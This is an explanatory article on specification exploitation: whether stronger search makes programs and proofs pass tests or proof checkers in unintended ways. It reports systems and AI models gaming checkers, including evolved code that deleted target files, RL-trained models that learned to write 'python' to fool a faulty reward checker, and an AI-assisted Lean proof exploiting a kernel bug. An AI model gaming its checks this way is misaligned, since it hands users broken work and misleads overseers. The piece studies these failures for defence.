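# Does specification exploitation grow with optimizer strength in formal settings?

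## What does it mean to satisfy a specification in an unintended way?

A formal specification is a condition on a program or proof that is precise enough for a machine to check. Programmers write specifications as test suites or logical contracts, and mathematicians who use computer proof systems write them as theorem statements. An automatic search, such as an evolutionary algorithm or a large language model, can then propose candidates until one passes. Occasionally the candidate that passes is nothing like what the person who wrote the specification intended. It is not obvious whether stronger search makes this more common, or whether it matters much if so.

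Someone who wants a function that sorts a list of numbers might write only one requirement, that the output be in order. This means that for any two positions i and j in the output, with i before j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement on every input, because an empty list has no pair of positions that could violate it.

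MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolving their code, on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests. The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 such anecdotes from researchers. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, shows a different program that meets the same condition by overwriting an array of length n with the numbers 1 through n, in order.

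The fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, each appearing as many times as before, in any order. Given [7, 3, 5], the empty list fails because three numbers are missing, and [1, 2, 3] fails because the input contains neither 1 nor 2. Only [3, 5, 7] meets both conditions. For any list of numbers, exactly one output does.

The specification still doesn't limit running time. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies both conditions, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. If the list holds records, two with the same key may also come out swapped, and an author who cares about their original order has to add another condition.

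The *specification* is the formal condition that a solution must meet. The *checker* is the program that tests a candidate against the specification and accepts or rejects it. An *intended solution* is one that meets the specification and that the specification's author would approve of after understanding it. An *unintended solution* is one that the checker accepts but the author would reject after understanding it. The empty-list program in the sorting case is therefore unintended even if the author never looks at it. Nobody can formalize this test, because a formal account of what the author would reject would just be a better specification.

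*Specification exploitation* occurs when a search returns a solution that satisfies the specification in an unintended way. The term implies no motive. GenProg, for example, mutates code and keeps whatever scores well. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a widely used list, uses the narrower term "specification gaming" only for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than merely a poor solution. Specification exploitation also includes a patch that passes every test but is wrong in some ordinary way. Hacks and mistakes both leave the user with a broken program, and they can be hard to tell apart from the program text alone.

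### A faulty specification or a faulty checker

The sorting case is an example of a *faulty specification*. The checker correctly confirmed that the output was in order, but the specification did not require the output to contain the same elements as the input. With a *faulty checker*, the specification may be perfect, but the program that enforces it accepts a candidate that does not meet it.

Some challenges in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a mathematical proof, leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Reservoir's documentation page *Comparator*, which describes a strict judge for Lean proofs, gives an example that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solver must supply a proposition P and prove that P is equivalent to the hypothesis. The challenge's author expects P to be "True" or "False", but a solver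 can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The proof is valid, but the answer is worthless because it leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The page advises that an additional verifier, possibly a human, must look at every solution of this kind.

*Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a bug in a proof checker. The Lean kernel mishandled an unusual kind of data type, and a malicious program could make it accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on this bug. The formal statement of the conjecture was correct, but the kernel accepted an invalid disproof of it.

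The two faults need different remedies. A second checker from a different team often catches what a faulty checker lets through. The independent Lean checker nanoda, for example, did not share the July bug, though Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Extra checkers don't help with the Riemann example, because they would all be right to accept the proof, so catching the fault takes someone who knows what the author meant. But a repair to a kernel protects every theorem checked with it, while the permutation condition protects only sorting functions.

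Some cases are hard to classify as either a misspecified scoring function or a faulty checker. In another GenProg experiment, the score rewarded programs whose output was close to a target output in a text file. One evolved program deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* classifies this as a misspecified scoring function. The case fits at least as well under faulty checkers, because the output never matched the target. A test suite is generally both the specification and most of the checker, so the choice of label can be a judgement call.

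### What acceptance guarantees

A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with an expected output or a condition on the output. Passing guarantees that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, but not that it will on any others. For example, if the only test for a sorting program feeds in [3, 1, 2] and expects [1, 2, 3], a program that overwrites an array of length n with the numbers 1 to n will pass. In practice, test suites can miss many incorrect programs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers rescored programs from 26 models against stronger tests, the share of problems solved within k attempts fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on k, and the ranking of the models changed.

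A formal contract covers all inputs at once. It has a precondition, which fixes the inputs that the program must handle, and a postcondition, which fixes what must be true of the output. A verifier then proves that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does. What stays open is whether the contract captures what its author wanted. In the extreme, a precondition that no input can meet makes any program correct. That particular flaw is rare: *VerusEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written contracts for the verifier Verus, found almost none. Subtler gaps are another matter. Fewer than half of the contracts that passed the verifier could be proved equivalent to the reference contracts. (Some of the rest may be equivalent too, with no proof found.)

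A contract also leaves open whatever it does not mention. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software in Lean, and proved that decompressing its compressed output gives back the original data for any input under a gigabyte. That theorem alone would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with mutated inputs. Over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had written a theorem about, and a memory error in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on.

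For a mathematical proof in Lean, the specification is the theorem statement, and acceptance guarantees that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. The strength of that guarantee depends on how the proof is checked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, from weakest to strongest. The first is the blue check marks in the editor, which suffice when everyone involved is honest. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) got them to appear beside a nonsense proof through a fault outside the kernel. The second is a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes gaps and custom assumptions. The third is a tool that replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The fourth is Comparator, which builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, compares its statement with a trusted copy and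 then replays it. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

Comparator is an improvement, but it has limits. A kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), did not affect it, but the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", fixed six days later, did. Even with flawless software, the formal statement in the trusted copy may differ in meaning from the informal claim it should express, which is called *misformalization*. The kernel cannot detect this because it has no access to the informal claim.

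### What counts as stronger search

*Optimizer strength* is how much search someone applies to a specification. It has four components, which need not move together:

- The number of attempts. Someone can sample a thousand programs instead of ten and submit one that passes, but as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out, resampling does not make weak tests any less likely to pass a wrong program.
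- The size of the search space. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, gave program synthesizers richer grammars to build programs from, and the tools did worse, partly because they overfitted.
- The quality of the proposals. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the wrong programs of more capable models pass the tests more often.
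- Training against the checker itself. During the training of a theorem-proving model, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports, the pass rate shot up around step 80 because the scripts around the Lean kernel left room to cheat.

Stroebl and colleagues also find that, among programs that pass, those from weaker models are wrong more often. This looks like the reverse of Iyengar's result, but both can be true because they concern different ratios. Stroebl's result is about the *wrong share*, which is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Iyengar's is about the *false-acceptance rate*, which is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts.

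Whether exploitation "grows" can depend on how it is measured, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct and pass. If 2% of the 900 wrong programs also pass, then 18 of the 118 accepted programs are wrong, or 15%. Suppose a strong model also writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 are correct and pass. If 30% of its 200 wrong programs also pass, then 60 of the 860 accepted programs are wrong, or 7%. The strong model has a false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong programs that pass) fifteen times as high, and more than three times as many of its wrong programs are accepted, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong is about half as large.

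### The growth view and the cheap-review view

On the *growth view*, stronger search finds more unintended solutions, so specifications that were once adequate stop being adequate. The argument starts from the observation in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that a loophole is often easier to reach than the real goal. For example, returning an empty list takes less code than sorting. A stronger search also finds loopholes that nobody thought to close because no earlier search had reached them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this worry for reward functions, the scores that reinforcement learning maximizes. They call a proxy score and the true score hackable if some change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. GenProg's patch fits this definition because it raised the test score by turning a program that sometimes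 failed to sort into one that never sorts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues also cite experiments in which both scores rose together for a while, then the true score collapsed as the proxy kept climbing. If that pattern carries over, the fact that a specification held up under weak search is poor evidence that it will hold up under strong search.

The *easy-review view* grants that the loopholes exist but holds that people or automated checks catch most of them with little effort, after which somebody repairs the specification. Many unintended solutions are obviously absurd. Running GenProg's patch on an actual list exposes the problem at once, and the permutation condition rules that patch out permanently. In the program repair anecdotes, changing the scoring function or banning certain behaviours eventually eliminated every exploit and produced working programs. Lean's developers pushed a fix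 for the Collatz bug one hour after the report. On this view, each exploit works like a bug report, and specifications improve with use. Reviewers can also use the stronger models, as Hulin's find illustrates.

Anecdotes will not settle whether exploitation grows with optimizer strength, because people can report only the exploits they notice, and the anecdotes do not all support the same answer. In one, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, the next run violated a different physical law, and they abandoned the collaboration.

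Better evidence for the growth view would be a rise in the share of wrong solutions when one component of search strength increases and the specification and checker stay fixed. Repaired specifications that break again at the next level of strength would also support it. The cheap-review view gains support if reviewers and automated checks stop nearly all exploits using a small fraction of the resources the search takes, and if few new exploits appear after a repair. A raw count of exploits does little to separate the views, because both predict more exploits when people run more search. The views differ on how many exploits get past review and on the resources needed to stop the rest.

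The answer matters directly for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a formal safety specification relative to a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) acknowledges that such a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system optimizes strongly.

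## Why might stronger search find more unintended solutions?

Suppose that a search delivers one of the candidates that the checker accepts. One of them is the intended solution and the other U are unintended. Suppose also that the search is w times as likely to land on the intended solution as on any particular unintended one, perhaps because the intended one looks more like code that people write. The chance of delivering the intended solution is then

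w / (w + U)

With U = 300 and w = 1, w/(w + U) is 1/301, or 0.3%. With w = 1,000, it is 77%. If a larger search space then raises U to 900 while w stays at 1,000, it falls to 53%. Returning to 77% would take w = 3,000, because only the ratio of w to U matters. In effect, the growth view is that U grows proportionally faster than w as search gets stronger.

These numbers are invented but plausible. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, typically found at most one correct patch per bug, among hundreds of wrong ones that passed every test.

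### More attempts

Extra attempts change neither w nor U. If the search collects more accepted candidates and picks one at random, the chance that it picks the intended one stays the same. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of success, using these quantities:

- p is the chance that one attempt is correct.
- τ is the chance that the checker accepts a correct candidate.
- f is the false-acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one.
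- a = τp is the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, rightly or wrongly.
- N is the number of attempts.

The chance of delivering a correct candidate is then

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N attempts, since it rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)^N. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*. Suppose the checker accepts every correct candidate, and each attempt hits the intended solution with probability wq and each of the U unintended solutions with probability q. Then a = wq and s = wq + Uq, so the ceiling equals w/(w + U).

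The weak model from the earlier invented example gets 10% of its programs right, and 2% of its wrong programs pass. This gives a = 0.1, s = 0.118 and a ceiling of 85%. The chance of delivering a correct program is 10% with one attempt, 61% with ten and 85% with fifty. The chance of delivering a wrong program rises from 1.8% to 11% to 15%. A count of exploits would therefore show an eightfold increase, although the share of passing programs that are wrong stays at 15%.

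That holds for a single task. Over a batch of tasks, the share of wrong programs can rise with more attempts, because some tasks are beyond the model and every program accepted on those is wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, and the checker accepts one in a thousand wrong programs. With one attempt per task, 0.3% of accepted programs are wrong. With a thousand attempts per task, the checker accepts a wrong program on 63% of the impossible tasks, and 39% of all delivered programs are wrong.

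Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the first few attempts solved the easy tasks, and the solutions added by later attempts were more often wrong. They calculate that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing were free. The error rate rose steeply for some models and gently for others, and they could not explain the difference.

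So limiting the number of attempts is an easy defence. One of Iyengar's bounds shows that false acceptances lower the success probability by at most N times f. With a checker whose f is 0.1%, ten attempts therefore lose at most one percentage point, but at ten thousand attempts N times f exceeds 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. The formulas assume that attempts on the same task are independent. A model that keeps producing near-copies of one program breaks that assumption, and the resulting error may be large when N is large.

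### Picking the best accepted candidate

People often want the fastest or shortest program that passes, rather than a random one. When they choose this way, more attempts can make the chosen program more likely to be wrong, even on a single task.

Suppose a sorting specification checks only the order of the output, and that 99% of the programs that pass sort correctly while 1% return an empty list, which takes almost no time. A passing program chosen at random is wrong 1% of the time. But if a search samples several passing programs and keeps the fastest, the result is wrong whenever the sample includes a program that returns an empty list. The chance of this is about 10% with 10 programs, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

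Iyengar proves a general result for systems that submit the top-scoring candidate. As N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible score, instead of the average a/s. This share may be higher or lower than a/s. For instance, if the unintended programs sort by trying every possible ordering, choosing the fastest program gets rid of them. Iyengar's data include both outcomes for a combined score from an ensemble of AI verifiers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, submitting the top scorer succeeded 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On graduate-level science questions, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

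### A larger search space

A larger search space can contain more unintended solutions that pass the same tests. For example, a program that reads three yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no output has 8 possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible behaviours. Five tests fix the output on five inputs and leave three free, so 2^3 = 8 behaviours pass, of which one is intended and U = 7 are not. If the search is restricted to a language that can express only 32 of the 256 behaviours, including the intended one, then 0.85 unintended behaviours pass the same five tests, averaged over all such languages.

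The same count also supports the view that review takes little effort. A sixth test halves the number of passing behaviours, which offsets a doubling of the space. Real tests overlap, so each one won't halve the number exactly, but a test author doesn't have to work twice as hard each time the space doubles.

Skalse and colleagues have a related result for reward functions. They imagine a robot that cleans some of three rooms for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, a score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the robot can't raise it by doing worse for the owner. This changes if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten earns 0.9 on the score and 1.9 by the owner's count. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the score now ranks the worse behaviour higher.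 They prove more generally that when all randomised behaviours are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. The theorem only addresses whether there is a change that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, and a search might never find one.

A larger space may also contain an intended solution that the smaller one lacked. In the opening example, tripling U cut the chance of success from 77% to 53%, so the larger space would have to contain the correct patch for about 46% more bugs to deliver as many correct patches as before. Long and Rinard's repair tools often produced fewer correct patches when their spaces grew, partly because wrong patches passed the tests first and partly because testing all the extra candidates took too long.

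### Better proposals

A better model raises the chance p that an attempt is correct. Its mistakes may also become harder for the checker to catch, which raises f. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of correct to wrong ones is

(τ / f) × (p / (1 − p))

With τ fixed, the wrong share falls if the odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than f does.

In the earlier invented comparison of a weak and a strong model, the odds that a program was right rose from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36, while f rose from 2% to 30%, a factor of 15. Because the odds grew more than f, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 15% to 7%. But people tend to give stronger models harder work. If the strong model got only 30% of its new tasks right and f stayed at 30%, then 41% of its accepted programs on those tasks would be wrong, even though it did better than the weak model on the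 old ones.

### Training against the checker

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model tries each problem several times, a checker passes or fails each answer, and training makes the passing answers more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO, a standard method of this kind, reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. It is less clear how this affects the share of wrong answers.

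Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out an idealised version of GRPO in which every update reaches its exact optimum and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If an output had probability π₀ before training, its new probability is

- π₀ × exp(ω₊/β) / Z if the checker accepts it, and
- π₀ × exp(−ω₋/β) / Z if the checker rejects it.

Here β is the strength of the penalty, ω₊ and ω₋ are positive numbers that depend on the current pass rate, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted output gets the same multiplier, so training doesn't change the ratio of intended to unintended solutions. Suppose a model starts out giving the intended solution 1% of the time and unintended ones 0.3% of the time. If training raises its pass rate to 97.5%, it gives the intended solution 75% of the time and unintended ones 22.5%. Unintended solutions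 make up 23% of accepted outputs both before and after training, but the model now produces them 75 times as often.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a kind of natural selection among types of answer. Without the penalty, when several correct types earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability, because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often. A checker that always accepts some wrong type of answer rewards it as much as a correct one, so whichever of the two starts out more common should win. Suppose w = 100 and U = 300. If the 300 unintended solutions have nothing in common, each starts out far less common than the intended one, and the intended one wins. If they all rely on the same trick and the model learns that trick as a single habit, the trick starts out three times as common as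 the intended solution and wins instead.

Random errors don't have this effect. In Rad and colleagues' model, a checker that errs at random still drives out wrong answers, but more slowly, as long as it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared kinds of checker error on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the right answer and plant faults in the checker. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and progress stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and then make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. The trigger word "Certainly"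 did less harm, because the models could put it in front of a mostly correct calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One faulty checker caused a collapse, while another with strictly more errors caused only a plateau.

Egashira and colleagues planted their faults, and natural ones can be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined the existing errors in a test suite already used for training. They report that these errors inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests, and that false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps. A plausible reason for the difference is that "python" works on every problem, so the model gets thousands of chances to learn it, whereas a gap in one exercise's tests helps only on that exercise. If so, the worrying faults are those shared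 by many tasks, such as a flaw in the script that runs all the tests.

The model must also produce an answer that exploits the fault before training can reinforce it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can't create a type of answer that starts with zero probability. This limit protects a checker from weak models more than from strong ones.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The term *Goodhart's law* now covers almost any case where a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, two of which matter most for specifications.

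*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random error, picking a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for a large positive error. When G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores M = 10 has an expected G of 5. A higher score is still better on average, but by less than it appears. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls this the easiest form to correct for, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the score. The precision ceiling works in much the same way, because anyone who knows a and s can calculate what share of accepted programs to distrust.

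*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. We expect programs that pass a test suite to work mostly because of our experience with programs that people wrote while trying to solve the task, but the fastest of a million machine-generated programs was not produced that way. *Embedded Agency* warns that this form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Of the Goodhart variants, this one best supports the view that exploitation grows with optimizer strength.

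The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also starts from M = G + error. With normally distributed errors, the law is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, then a higher M goes with a lower G among the top-scoring options. The empty-list program resembles such an error because its extreme speed has nothing to do with sorting.

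The other two variants are *causal Goodhart*, where someone intervenes on the measure or its causes and breaks the link to the goal, and *adversarial Goodhart*, where another agent with different goals exploits the measure. A teacher who changes grades is an example of causal Goodhart, and the evolved program that deleted the target files in the GenProg experiment is arguably another.

A pass/fail checker differs from the measures in most of these models because no candidate can score higher than "pass", so the checker doesn't favor further changes to a candidate that already passes. A search instead reaches extremes by optimizing a second objective, such as speed, or by proposing candidates unlike any the test author had in mind.

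### Where the argument fails

A large U need not make the ratio w/(w + U) small, because a language model writes a program one choice at a time and its preferences multiply. Suppose a natural solution and a bizarre one differ in 20 choices, and the model favours the natural option two to one at each. Then w is 2^20, or about a million, and even with 300 bizarre solutions the model produces the intended one 99.97% of the time. Slightly stronger preferences at each step could outweigh a very large increase in U.

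A real example is Prophet, one of the two program repair tools that Long and Rinard studied. It learned from past human patches which changes look natural. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of those, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. With U = 300, that success rate would require a w of about 1,100.

Natural-looking mistakes are harder to rule out. A patch that is off by one may differ from the correct patch in a single choice, so the same two-to-one preference gives only w = 2 against it. Ten such near misses would leave the intended solution with a 17% chance. As models get better at writing natural code, the unintended solutions that remain should therefore look less like an empty list and more like an ordinary bug, which would make them harder to catch for reviewers who rely on hacks looking absurd.

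The argument also fails when there are no unintended solutions (U = 0). In the three-input example, testing all eight input combinations leaves only the intended behaviour, however large the language is. The order and permutation conditions do the same for sorting lists of numbers of any length. Both cases require a sound checker, because a bug in the checker adds unintended solutions. They also require that the specification's author care only about the output, since neither sorting condition limits running time.

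## How can optimizer strength and exploitation be measured?

Three of the four components of optimizer strength have obvious units: attempts, candidates in the search space, and training steps. The fourth, the quality of a model's proposals, has no obvious unit, so researchers usually measure it by the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. Exploitation is harder to measure because the checker has, by definition, accepted every unintended solution. Counting these solutions requires a second, more accurate check, which for short Python programs is usually a larger test suite.

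### A larger test suite as ground truth

HumanEval has 164 tasks, each with a short English description and a set of tests, 9.6 on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764 tests per task and called the result HumanEval+. They showed ChatGPT a reference solution for each task and asked it for difficult inputs. A program then made many small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded any input that the task doesn't allow. A candidate solution fails if its output differs from the reference solution's on any input.

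The extra tests in HumanEval+ caught an error in one of ChatGPT's programs. The program was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed HumanEval because the elements happened to come out in order on the few small inputs there, but they came out in the wrong order on one of the HumanEval+ inputs.

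MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, has a similar extension called MBPP+, with about 105 tests per task compared with three in the original. In the studies below, the original tests are the checker, and the extended tests stand in for the author's judgement. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones counts as an unintended solution.

### Weaker models have a higher wrong share

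Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the extended tests on the programs that passed the original tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. The relationship was roughly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. For some weak models, a program that had passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling, because its success rate levels off at the precision ceiling.

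Most of the wrong programs the researchers inspected had ordinary bugs. CodeGen-6B was asked for the positive numbers in a list and wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. HumanEval's tests for that task missed the bug because they used only whole numbers. Another program was correct but so slow that it timed out on large inputs. Wrong programs that passed also followed style instructions, such as how to name variables, less well than correct ones.

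Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks, but the trend could also arise just because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose the tests accepted every correct program and 10% of every model's wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time would have a wrong share of 29%, and one that is right 80% of the time would have a wrong share of 2.4%. So a high wrong share doesn't mean that a weak model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests.

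### Stronger models have a higher false-acceptance rate

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured each model's false-acceptance rate, which is the share of programs failing the extended tests that pass the original ones. On HumanEval this rate ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its false-acceptance rate is 0.97 across 17 models, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. On MBPP it is 0.95 across ten models. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs by three models on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and found the same ordering.

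Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues. This is confusing because both papers use the term "false positive rate", but Stroebl and colleagues' main result is about the wrong share. On HumanEval and MBPP, both trends come from the same release of programs.

When the checker is a language model, the false-acceptance rate also rises with the strength of the model being checked. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing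 a case, and then reason consistently from it.

### Whether the intended solution is within reach

The earlier hypothetical comparison of a weak and a strong model showed how both trends can hold at once, but it left out tasks that neither model can solve. Suppose each model makes 1,000 attempts on each of two sets of tasks, and the checker again accepts every correct program. On the first set, the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong model 90%. On the second set, neither model can find the intended solution. The false-acceptance rate on both sets is 2% for the weak model and 30% for the strong one.

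| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, within reach | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| Strong model, within reach | 900 | 30 | 3% |
| Weak model, out of reach | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Strong model, out of reach | 0 | 300 | 100% |

On the first set of tasks, an accepted program is much more likely to be correct if the strong model wrote it. The strong model keeps an advantage as long as it is right more than 62.5% of the time. Below that, the share of its accepted programs that are wrong exceeds the weak model's 15%.

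On the second set, the wrong share is useless for comparing the models because it is 100% for both. However, the strong model gives the user a wrong program instead of a plain failure fifteen times as often. Whether exploitation grows with the quality of proposals therefore depends on whether the model can find the intended solution. The false-acceptance rate matters most for tasks at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, and a benchmark can measure it directly by making its tasks impossible, as ImpossibleBench does for coding agents.

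Zhou and colleagues' data include a real case of the first kind. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B's. Among the answers left after GPT-4o filtered out those it judged wrong, the lead was 2.5 points. The filter helped the smaller model more because that model's mistakes were easier to spot.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that, on a sample of 24 HumanEval tasks, frontier models got only 3 to 12% of programs wrong on the first try. With so few wrong programs, it is hard to measure the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. GPT-5.3-codex, for example, wrote 6 wrong programs out of 72. If two of those six had passed the original tests, the estimated rate would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 78%.

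Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people look for flawed reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. The intended solution includes a valid derivation, but the checker compares only the final answer, so flawed reasoning can pass. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of right answers that rested on flawed reasoning was larger on harder benchmarks.

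### Checkers with an adjustable threshold

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict. A *reward model*, for instance, is a model trained to rate answers, and a user can accept every answer that scores above some threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare the wrong answers of Llama-3.1-70B with those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what would be expected by chance.

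The reward models seem to give the large model's answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the small model's correct answers score around 6 and its wrong ones around 4, while the large model's score around 7 and 5. A threshold of 5 rejects most of the small model's wrong answers but only about half of the large model's. A threshold of 6 rejects most of the large model's wrong answers and passes its correct ones about as often as a threshold of 5 passes the small model's.

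This supports the cheap-review view, since one adjustment removes the whole effect. But the comparison covers only two models from one family, and the adjustment requires a set of answers from each new model that are already known to be correct. Test suites also have no threshold to adjust, so the only option is to write more tests. Zhou and colleagues' result may partly reflect the same kind of leniency, because their judges also accepted somewhat more of the stronger models' correct answers, but that increase was small compared with the rise in false acceptances.

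### Task difficulty

A strong model's wrong programs come from different tasks than a weak model's, and this can raise the false-acceptance rate even if the mistakes are no subtler. For example, nine of ten tasks might have tests that catch every wrong program, while the tenth has tests that pass 30% of them. A weak model that fails all ten tasks has an average false-acceptance rate of 3%. A strong model that always solves the first nine fails only on the tenth, so its rate is 30%, even though the tenth task's tests accept 30% of each model's wrong programs. Averaging the rates task by task, as Iyengar does, doesn't remove this effect.

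Comparing models on tasks that all of them sometimes get wrong removes most of the effect of task choice. Zhou and colleagues did this, and the rate still rose steeply, so task choice can't fully explain the rise for language-model judges. It could still explain a good part of the rise from 1.5% to 31% on HumanEval.

The wrong share is undefined for tasks on which a model never passes the tests. Command Light, one of the weaker models, never passed on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks, even with 1,000 attempts at each. Leaving those tasks out probably makes its wrong share look too low, since they are likely to be its hardest. Stroebl and colleagues therefore report upper and lower bounds that count such tasks as entirely correct or entirely wrong.

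### Errors in the ground truth

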